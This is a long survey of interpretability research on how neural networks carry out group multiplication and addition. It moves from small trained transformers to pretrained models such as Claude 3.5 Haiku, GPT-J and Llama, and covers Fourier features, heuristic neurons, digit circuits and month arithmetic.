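Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of things that can be combined and undone according to fixed rules. Another is $S_5$, the set of 120 ways to shuffle five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order affects the result. If networks handle shuffles the way they handle sums, at least the algorithm carries over to a task without numbers.

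Chughtai and colleagues argued that it does. Turning through an angle can be written as multiplication by a 2 × 2 matrix, and every element of every finite group can likewise be written as a matrix. They proposed that a network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition it reduces to $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock would be a special case. In a network trained on $S_5$, two such scores accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Which matrices a network used, and how many, varied with its random starting point. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds in a weak form, in which the general principle is shared and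 the particular circuits are arbitrary.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron distinguished between sets of shuffles called cosets, and, apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices. One coset, for example, is the set of shuffles that send object 1 to position 5. Each neuron helps rule out one coset for the answer, and 25 facts of this kind are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles. To test this explanation, they replaced the neurons' usual response, which cuts off negative values, with the absolute value. The loss fell, as their account predicted, though the matrix account gives no reason to expect this.

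Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrix and coset accounts each described part of the mechanism. The network's matrices rearrange a small fixed set of vectors, much as turning a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. A neuron built from such a set is tied to one matrix representation and also takes constant values on cosets. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the two accounts as unified on this basis.

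To help settle such disputes, Wu and colleagues also turned each explanation into a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good explanation should give a quick proof and a high guaranteed accuracy. For all 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the coset explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed almost nothing. Many of the networks where it failed did not work the way it describes.

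They then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset procedure as described, and got results in the same direction as before. An intervention can refute an explanation, but passing one supports the explanation less than it seems to. This is even more true for language models, where nobody can write the proof.

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculate before training, from a group's multiplication table alone, which subspace of the inputs a network will come to use. For $S_5$, this subspace has 16 of the 120 dimensions. Networks confined to it from the start generalised after a median of 150 training steps instead of 64,050. A network given only whether each shuffle is odd or even can get at most one pair in sixty right. Two subspaces fit $S_5$ equally well, and the theory does not determine which one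 a network will use. This is another case of weak universality, but here the possible solutions were worked out in advance.

### Addition joined to lookup

A network that only adds cannot show how a mechanism for addition works alongside anything else. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 59 in problems such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?. The two terms could be numbers, variables, or one of each, so the network often had to look up a value before adding.

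The first layer labels each assigned number with the name of the variable just before it and copies the two terms of the sum to the final position. In the second layer, attention at that position matches names to find the values, such as 17 for b, and passes them to the MLP, which adds them. When the sum contains only numbers, attention retrieves them directly and the same MLP adds them. Exoo and colleagues checked this by isolating the adding part and testing it on every pair of numbers, and it got 99.94% right. Its neurons' responses to each input follow a cosine wave, as in the networks of McCracken and colleagues.

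Because its parts are separate, the network can handle combinations that were not in its training data. The researchers kept some variables out of the first position of the sum during training, and excluded some pairs of numbers from the training data in any form. The network scored 99.6% and 99.4% on these cases, respectively. It still needed some training examples that combined the skills, and failed to generalise to two-variable problems when training contained fewer than about one of them for every five plain sums.

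This is the clearest example of component reuse, although the detailed analysis covers a single training run. It also shows that a theory of addition explains little once a problem has another step. The network's use of angles doesn't explain how it finds the value of b, which attention heads do by matching names. Matching names is useful in many tasks that contain no sums, so if anything from this network carries over to a question about where someone left their keys, it is more likely to be the lookup than the addition.

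### Trees and board games

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a small network whose task involves no arithmetic. The six-layer transformer receives a jumbled list of the connections in a branching tree and has to find the path from the root to a given endpoint. It works backwards from the endpoint. An attention head finds the connection that leads to the endpoint and copies the node it came from, then the next layer does the same for that node, and so on, one step per layer. Because the number of layers limits how many steps it can trace this way, the network also works out parts of the path at other positions in the text and joins them later.

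This mechanism most resembles the lookup in *Assign and Add*, where attention also matches a name and copies what goes with it. It uses none of the circles or trigonometry found in modular addition, so a researcher who knew only that result would have looked for the wrong thing. Knowing how attention heads match and copy would have been a good start.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, though they needed a non-linear readout. When they edited the activations to flip a disc, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then found that a linear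 readout worked if it labelled discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

That experience recurs across these tasks. Modular addition looks chaotic until one describes numbers by their angles, and the shuffling network was hard to read until Stander and colleagues sorted its activity by coset. In both cases the network divided up the problem in a way that did not come naturally to people, and much of the researchers' work was finding that division. The networks also often compute in parallel, using several frequencies or several fragments of a path.

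The Fourier features do not recur outside groups because they depend on the symmetry of the task. Jeong and colleagues derive the network's solution from this symmetry, in which every element plays much the same role as every other. Neither a tree with a root and endpoints nor a set of premises has this symmetry.

### What a complete account is worth

Small networks are the best place to test whether an interpretation method can be trusted, because a researcher can repeat the training a hundred times and sometimes prove that an explanation is right. The work on $S_5$ is a reason for caution, since two careful teams studied the same network design on the same task and described different algorithms. Stander and colleagues point out that they found the work hard even with access to every possible input and well-developed mathematics for the task, advantages nobody has with real models.

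Such a network doesn't show what a model trained on all kinds of text will do. A network trained only on sums modulo 113 is under no pressure to learn anything except a way of adding modulo 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark found Fourier features in pretrained language models, but that took a separate investigation, and finding out whether Llama adds months on a circle of twelve takes another.

In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticises a study by Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu, who trained a transformer from scratch on synthetic word problems and drew conclusions about how language models reason. Davis argues that a transformer trained only on such problems is not a language model at all. He also objects that the problems are barely English. One sentence gives the number of "each Film Studio's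 School Daypack", and nearly all the others follow the same template. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so if seven children have 20 cookies each, they have two cookies in total. There are only 1,587 possible additions, subtractions and multiplications, which makes the reported accuracy of 99% unsurprising.

Davis accepts one of the findings, that the network learned to give the shortest solution and skip unnecessary steps, but does not judge the methods used to look inside it. Davis also anticipates the reply that the study was meant to examine transformers in an idealised setting, as physicists do, rather than a realistic one, and asks why the problems were then written as stories instead of abstract equations modulo 23.

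The networks in this line of research mostly pass that test, because their tasks are openly abstract. The criticism applies when researchers extend their conclusions from the network to language models in general. Exoo and colleagues, for example, begin with the abilities of large language models and suggest that generalising to new combinations may be a natural result of how transformers are built up from parts. Their network shows that this can happen. Only work on language models can settle whether it happens there, since the same components must also deal with grammar, facts and several ways of writing a number.

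## How pretrained language models add numbers

Researchers have described pretrained language models as adding with trigonometry, a collection of rules of thumb, separate circuits for separate digits, or a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit. These descriptions overlap more than their names suggest, and several come from studies of the same models.

### One sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, completes "36+59=". Single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for its MLPs made of 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They graphed how the features active on this prompt influenced one another, then checked the graph by suppressing some of those features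 in the original model.

The graph has two main paths. On the first, a feature for "add something near 57" feeds one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". On the second, a feature for "ends in 9" feeds one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5". The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

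Neither path carries a one from the units to the tens, although Claude describes its method that way when asked. The first path's estimate makes the carry unnecessary. Numbers that end in 5 are 10 apart, so 95 is the closest one to any estimate between 90 and 100.

The features in the middle of each path work like entries in an addition table because a single feature cannot reliably detect a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature switches on when the signals it receives add up to more than zero. To detect "the sum is 5", it would have to switch on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 combine the same four signals in different pairs, so at least one of these pairs must also total more than zero, and the feature would switch on for a sum of 4 or 6 as well. A network can avoid this by first recognising particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, and then pooling the pairs that have the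 same result.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 produced 91. These errors fit the two-path account well. But the method takes the attention heads' behaviour on the prompt as given, so the graph doesn't explain how the heads find the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Since Anthropic does not publish the model's weights, the other accounts of addition come from different models.

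### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add with a version of the clock, the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network. They first asked how these models represent a number $a$ at the position of its token, and found that a fairly simple formula fits:

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

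The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first entry grows steadily with the number, while the others go round in circles. A line and one circle together trace out a corkscrew, so the researchers call the whole shape a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle. For 36 + 59, that works out as follows:

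| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |

As in the small network, several circles separate the possible answers better than one. On the circle of period 100, 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart. On the circle of period 10 they are 36° apart, but 85 and 95 coincide. The long period therefore works roughly like the estimate in Claude, and the short periods work like the last-digit path. The straight line separates 95 from 195, which coincide on both circles.

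Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it sums with the wrong first number and patching the activation at that number's position. At the best layer, patching in the true activation for the right number raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. The fitted helix, which has only nine terms, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine directions chosen to capture as much variation as possible and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the nine directions on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the models' representation of numbers probably has further structure.

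The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark found components in GPT-J that convert the helices of the two numbers into the helix of the sum, but they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that the clock would use to do this. The helix of the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had earlier tested Fourier features by removing them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. Each component raises the logits of some answers and lowers those of others. They split this pattern into slow waves, which favour a broad region of numbers, and fast waves, with periods of about 10 or less, which favour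 every second, fifth or tenth number. They then filtered out one kind of wave at a time and measured accuracy.

| Components filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the low-frequency components of the MLPs' outputs caused errors of 10, 50 or 100 in the model's answers, but the last digit was still correct. Removing the high-frequency components of the attention outputs caused errors of less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly performs modular addition.

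This division of labour doesn't match GPT-J, where the MLPs do most of the adding. The difference may be due to GPT-2 XL's extra training on sums, but it may also be due to what the filter measures. Five important heads in GPT-J, four of them in layers 24 to 26, pass a finished sum from earlier MLPs to the output. A filter applied to such heads would remove the last digit even though they didn't calculate it. The experiment therefore identifies the components that pass on the remainders, which may not be the ones that calculate them.

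### Why the same periods keep appearing

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, newer non-transformer models, and older, much simpler word embeddings. They also found the peaks in a count of how often each number occurs in training text, presumably because people favour round numbers. A peak by itself is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about remainders.

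A stricter test is whether a simple linear classifier can recover a number's remainder from its embedding, the vector with which the model first represents the token. Fu and colleagues score this as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect for any period $T$. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. For the last digit, a transformer scored 0.85, and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored about 0, even though its peak at period 10 was larger.

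The two measurements can disagree because a peak depends only on averages. A peak is high when the average embedding of numbers ending in 5 lies far from the average for numbers ending in 6. If the numbers within each group are scattered even more widely in the same directions, the groups overlap and no classifier can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for reading off remainders. The two studies of addition are less vulnerable to this objection because the researchers in both altered the Fourier features and saw the answers change.

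The researchers also altered the training text to find out where usable remainders come from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to overall number frequencies, the peaks remained but $\kappa$ fell to chance. Swapping numbers between texts, so that they no longer fit the surrounding words, lowered $\kappa$ from 0.85 to 0.29. When each training sequence contained only one number, $\kappa$ was 0.45. A model therefore learns about last digits from the words and other numbers near a number, without needing to see any sums.

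Training on sums can also produce remainders, but only under some conditions. Llama's tokenizer splits a nine-digit number into three tokens of three digits, so each token of the answer has to satisfy

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. This is modular addition, and transformers trained on such sums developed almost perfect remainders for 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer fitted into one token, nothing wrapped round and the representations varied with the training method and the random starting point.

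That helps explain an earlier result from Zhou and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on their single-token sums and found no Fourier features in it. Its accuracy stopped at 94.4%. A smaller GPT-2 trained the same way reached only 54% because it lacked the features that pretrained models learn from ordinary text. It got every test sum right when they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model and kept those fixed.

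Fu and colleagues also trained networks to add in other number systems. In base 15, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 became readable, while in base 16 the networks learned no usable remainders. Fourier features therefore depend a good deal on how people write numbers.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic at the level of individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit for the four basic operations with an average faithfulness of 0.96. They could reproduce the model's behaviour while keeping only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, in the MLPs that write the answer. Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active on 226 − 68 because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another might respond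 whenever the first number is even.

No single neuron of this kind can determine that the answer is 158. Each one slightly raises the logit of 158, along with the logits of many wrong answers, and the model outputs 158 because its logit gets the largest total boost. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics, since the rules seem to contribute independently and in no particular order. A program sorted the neurons by type of rule, and 91% of the top 3,200 for each operation fitted at least one type. However, the criterion was fairly loose, since it required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and those its rule should cover.

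They then disabled all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the prompts the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually fell less on other prompts. The remaining rules presumably made up for some of the loss. When the researchers instead chose neurons to match a particular prompt, disabling 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

That last result held throughout Pythia's training, from the first checkpoint that could do arithmetic well to the final one. The rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. By contrast, the small network studied by Nanda and colleagues memorised answers before it learned the clock algorithm.

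The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but together these neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The researchers had expected the model to fail where it had too few rules.

### Digit by digit

Llama 3 reads and writes 578 as a single token, so it doesn't have to process the three digits separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that it does so to a considerable extent. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on which digits are being added in a given column. For instance, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both require adding 7 + 1 in the units column, so a neuron involved in that column should respond similarly to both.

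To test these neurons, researchers ran the model on 347 + 231, whose answer is 578, and replaced the activity of the neurons for the units digit with their activity on 261 + 512, whose answer is 773. If the digit columns are independent, the model should answer 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the expected answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

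When a swap had an effect, it mostly changed the intended digit and left the others alone, which is good evidence that the circuits for different digits are partly separate. But the circuits are large. In Llama 3 8B, they contain about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The difference probably comes from how the neurons were selected, since a neuron can respond reliably to a digit without having much effect on the answer.

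The main experiments used only sums without carries. A further test took its replacement values from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The model's output shifted mostly towards 572, which keeps the original tens digit, and much less towards 582, which adds the carry. The units neurons therefore supply a digit without its carry, which must come from another part of the network.

The digit account and the two-path account predict different results here. If the estimate is about 578 and the last digit is 2, the nearest candidate is 582, which is 4 away, while 572 is 6 away. A model that relied on a rough estimate should have been more likely to output 582. Llama 3 8B therefore seems to get the tens digit from something more precise than a rough estimate of the answer. Claude may work differently, or may handle two-digit sums differently from three-digit ones.

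The tokenizer also affects how a model adds. Gemma 2 9B's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the model writes one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues found that it mostly computes the digit it is about to write. When computing the hundreds digit, it uses a large circuit for the hundreds, a circuit for the tens that shrinks sharply after a few layers and may check for a carry, and no circuit for the units.

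### One algorithm or many rules

Most of these accounts can describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron follows a wave of period 10 in the answer and is active only near the wave's peak. It will respond to answers ending in, say, 4, 5 or 6, which looks like a rule about last digits. With a period of 100, it would respond to a range of answers in each hundred. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons as sums of such waves plus a straight line, and the modelled neurons did about 75% as well as the real ones. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons from GPT-J by heuristic.

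Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits. Among the units neurons, they found one that responds to even answers, and among the hundreds neurons, one that responds to answers from 900 to 999. They base this suggestion on a small sample inspected by eye. Some components are harder to translate between descriptions. For example, some of Claude's features respond to any answer that begins with 9, a pattern that a few smooth waves describe poorly.

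An algorithm for addition should be one short procedure that handles every sum in the same way. In a bag of heuristics, each rule covers only some sums, and the list of rules has to grow with the range of numbers. Testing larger numbers could help tell the two apart, but for Llama 3 sums above 999 are a different task because the answer takes several tokens.

Disabling neurons of one type can't show whether the model uses a clock or independent rules either. In a clock, different neurons peak at different angles, so disabling those that peak at one angle would also harm some sums more than others. Removing a whole period from every component at once would be more informative. If the model uses a clock, all sums should lose the same kind of precision, whereas independent rules should fail more unevenly. The filters that Zhou and colleagues applied come close to this, and they produced one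 kind of error at a time, which favours a common procedure. However, their model had been fine-tuned on sums, which may have made its method more uniform.

Mistakes by models without such fine-tuning support the same conclusion. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J four worked examples and then a sum, 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, so the last digit was right. The figure was 73% for Microsoft's Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM 2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A collection of unrelated rules could produce this pattern, but we would expect it from a procedure that works out the size and the last digit separately.

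Most likely, the models use one overall procedure that combines information about the answer's size with information about its remainders or digits, and thousands of neurons implement it by responding to particular ranges and patterns. "Algorithm" describes the overall procedure, and "heuristics" describes what the neurons do. Nobody has yet shown how GPT-J turns two helices into one or which part of Llama 3 supplies the carry.

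### Where the work happens

Researchers agree much more closely about location. Stolfo and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that attention heads in GPT-J bring the numbers to the end of the prompt and that MLPs there produce the result. Later studies have specified the layers:

| Model | Layers | Heads deliver the numbers | MLPs work on the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 28 | Mostly 9 to 14 | 14 to 18 build the sum, 19 to 27 turn it into a token |
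| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15 and 16 | A classifier can read the answer from layer 16 on |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | 12 to 19 | The answer emerges from about layer 26 for small sums and 35 for larger ones |

The figures for GPT-NeoX-20B come from the separate study by Baeumel and colleagues, which compared it with GPT-2 XL. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. GPT-2 XL, which is poor at arithmetic without fine-tuning, showed no clear difference between the roles of attention heads and MLPs.

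In GPT-J, just 20 of the 448 attention heads account for about 84% of the effect of all the heads. Eleven of these 20 carry the two numbers to the last position, and only four seem able to help combine them. The MLPs matter more, and 11 of the 28 account for 95% of the effect of all the MLPs.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, measured how little communication between positions Llama 3 8B needs to add three numbers. They restricted the model in three stages. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the activations at each position with an average over other sums that had the same token there. If the token is 42, for example, this average can encode that number and the fact that it belongs to a sum, but nothing about the other two numbers. For the next two layers, they let the last position attend to the others. After that, each position could attend only to itself and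 to the marker that opens every prompt.

The restricted model still gave the right answer on 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Making the positions wait one more layer destroyed its performance. Mamidanna and colleagues also removed 59 of the 64 heads in the two delivery layers and kept 95% accuracy. Three of the remaining five heads each attended to one of the three numbers.

The restricted model could not add the first two numbers at the second number's position and pass on the subtotal, because that position never received the first number. The full model might still do this, so the experiment shows only that computation at the last position is enough. The restriction also reduced accuracy more on other problems. On sums of two numbers, Llama 3 8B retained 85% of its correct answers, while Pythia retained only 62% and GPT-J 65%, even with seven or eight delivery layers.

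A subtotal can still appear later in the same forward pass. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 3B expressions such as 2 + 3 * 3, where the model should multiply first. They applied the logit lens to the 4,401 expressions it answered correctly. In 63.6% of them, the intermediate result (9 in this example) was the top prediction at some layer from 16 onwards, and it reached the top only after an MLP. Some of these cases may be accidental, because multiplying or dividing by 1 gives an intermediate result that is already in the prompt.

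The evidence that the model represents the order of operations is weaker. A classifier could tell with 100% accuracy, from the activations at an operator, whether that operator came first or second in the calculation. But in these expressions a plus sign comes first exactly when it is inside brackets, so for plus signs the classifier only had to detect an open bracket. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also swapped parts of the two operators' activations, which in some cases made the model favour the left-to-right answer, such as 15 for 2 + 3 * 3. That is better evidence, but they report it only for selected examples.

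Different operations may use different neurons even when they rely on the same layers and positions. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B mattered only for that operation. Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each digit in addition and subtraction, and found that 19% overlapped for the units, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. These figures are a baseline for judging how much addition overlaps with deduction or planning.

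## The same sums in words, code and calendars

A finding about addition should carry over most easily to other problems that contain a sum. "What month is six months after August?" requires adding 6 and 8, even though it contains no digits and its answer is a month. A word problem, a line of Python or a table of costs can contain the same sum.

### Six months after August

The small networks that add on a circle suggest one way a model might answer the question, since the months form a cycle of twelve. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent both the months and the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. They gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the word "Monday", they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest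 of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The natural guess was that the model starts at Monday's angle and turns two sevenths of the way round.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B does something else. It computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock, adding up to two full cycles, and also gave it plain sums of two numbers up to 100. Its accuracy depended heavily on whether the answer wrapped round to the start of the cycle:

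| Task | Answer does not wrap round | Answer wraps round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

If the model added months on a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Large offsets account for part of the gap, but even when the count passed December only once, the model got just 68.1% right. These errors are only suggestive, because Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right in tests by Engels and colleagues, and more than half of those questions pass December. Their prompt was different, and they took the highest-scoring of the twelve month names as the model's answer.

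To find where the model combines the starting month with the offset, Feucht and colleagues patched each separately. For the starting month, they adjusted a small set of directions in the residual stream until patching along those directions alone had the expected effect. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Eight directions out of 4,096 were enough. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last position of the prompt, such patches gave the expected answer in 93.4% of tests for the starting month and 97.5% for the offset. Just after that MLP, neither patch worked reliably, but the researchers could now patch the result with 85.2% accuracy.

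The result also became available after layer 18 for weekdays, hours and plain sums. But in plain sums, the two inputs were harder to separate before that point, and patching them worked only 62% to 64% of the time. The researchers could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays in the result at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs.

A more decisive test has to distinguish 14 from 2. Both correspond to February, so a circle of twelve puts them at the same point, while some of the circles that models use for ordinary numbers keep them apart:

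| Period of the circle | Angle for 2 | Angle for 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 60° | 60° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° |
| 2 | 0° | 0° |

The researchers took the result from "six months after August" and patched it into an unrelated plain sum. In more than 60% of such patches, the model output the full total or that total plus 100 (here, 14 or 114). It never output a month. The patch could not have brought back the 14 if the model had already reduced the total to a month. Two questions that both had the answer March, one with a total of 3 and the other with a total of 15, led to different numbers. The extra 100 may appear because calendar questions never involve hundreds, so the patch does not set the hundreds digit.

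Patching also worked in the other direction. When the researchers patched the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. It converted such totals to months about as accurately as it normally answers month questions, and the success rate was at least 40% for weekdays and hours too. The totals from weekday questions were four too high, as if Monday were day 5. The researchers adjusted for this shift in their tests but do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

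These results are compatible with the earlier intervention on the circle. Moving "Monday" to another point changes the day the model starts from, whatever method it then uses to add. The intervention therefore shows that position on the circle encodes the day, but not that the model adds by moving around the circle.

The circle seems to represent weekdays more as seven separate points than as a continuous range. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the weekday activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as expected if the days are separate states. They also tested whether the gaps between days represent the time of day. Adding a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, about as much as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy", whereas neighbouring days are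 44° to 60° apart. A model could still add whole days by moving between the seven points, so these results alone don't rule out addition on the circle, but they make the circle's shape a poor guide to what the model computes.

### The 28 neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write strongly to the directions carrying the result. They found 28 for plain sums, about 0.2% of the layer. Using the same criterion, they found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. Each of the 28 responds periodically to the total, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. None has a period of 7, 12 or 24, so the model uses the same base-10 Fourier features for dates and times as for numbers.

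The researchers tested the 28 neurons by zeroing either their activations or those of all the other neurons in this layer's MLP. The calendar figures here are for offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unaltered model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
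| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of the layer's contribution to all four tasks. Both tests left the rest of the model intact, so they don't show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. Accuracy also stayed well above chance without them, so other components must contribute. When only the 28 remained in the layer, most of the new errors on plain sums involved two large numbers, so the search probably missed some neurons with long periods.

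These neurons also suggest how a model might multiply the sines and cosines of two numbers, the step that researchers could not isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the offset. In one neuron of period 5, for example, one value is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other is active for offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. On plain sums, the separation is less clear because both values respond to both numbers.

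In another test, the researchers trained linear readouts to find the circles using only plain sums, then used them to change the total in calendar questions. For "four months after March", the total is 7 and the answer is July, so changing the total to 6 should give June. On average over many prompts, these changes shifted the model towards the intended answers, which is good evidence that the later layers use the circles the same way across tasks.

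However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than they naturally are, and the results varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, acknowledges the unnatural strength and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The patching results are stronger evidence because they use activations that the model itself produced.

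The small networks may have behaved differently because they had no ordinary addition to reuse, while a language model learns addition for many purposes. Goodfire suggests that training encourages models to reuse existing mechanisms because they have a limited number of parameters. Llama 3.1 8B is poor at explicit questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?", although finding the month six months after August requires the same calculation. It may have learned that 14 corresponds to February without learning a general way to take remainders.

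The researchers tested one model on three kinds of cycle, using only questions that require counting forwards. They did not test "four months before July" or ask how many months separate two dates. They also did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February.

### Sums hidden in ordinary text

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses its addition features in texts that, unlike calendar questions, don't ask for a calculation. One feature, which they had found in 36 + 59, responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where one observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. There the feature helped predict that the observation would end at minute 45. It was also active in a table where costs rose by a fixed amount.

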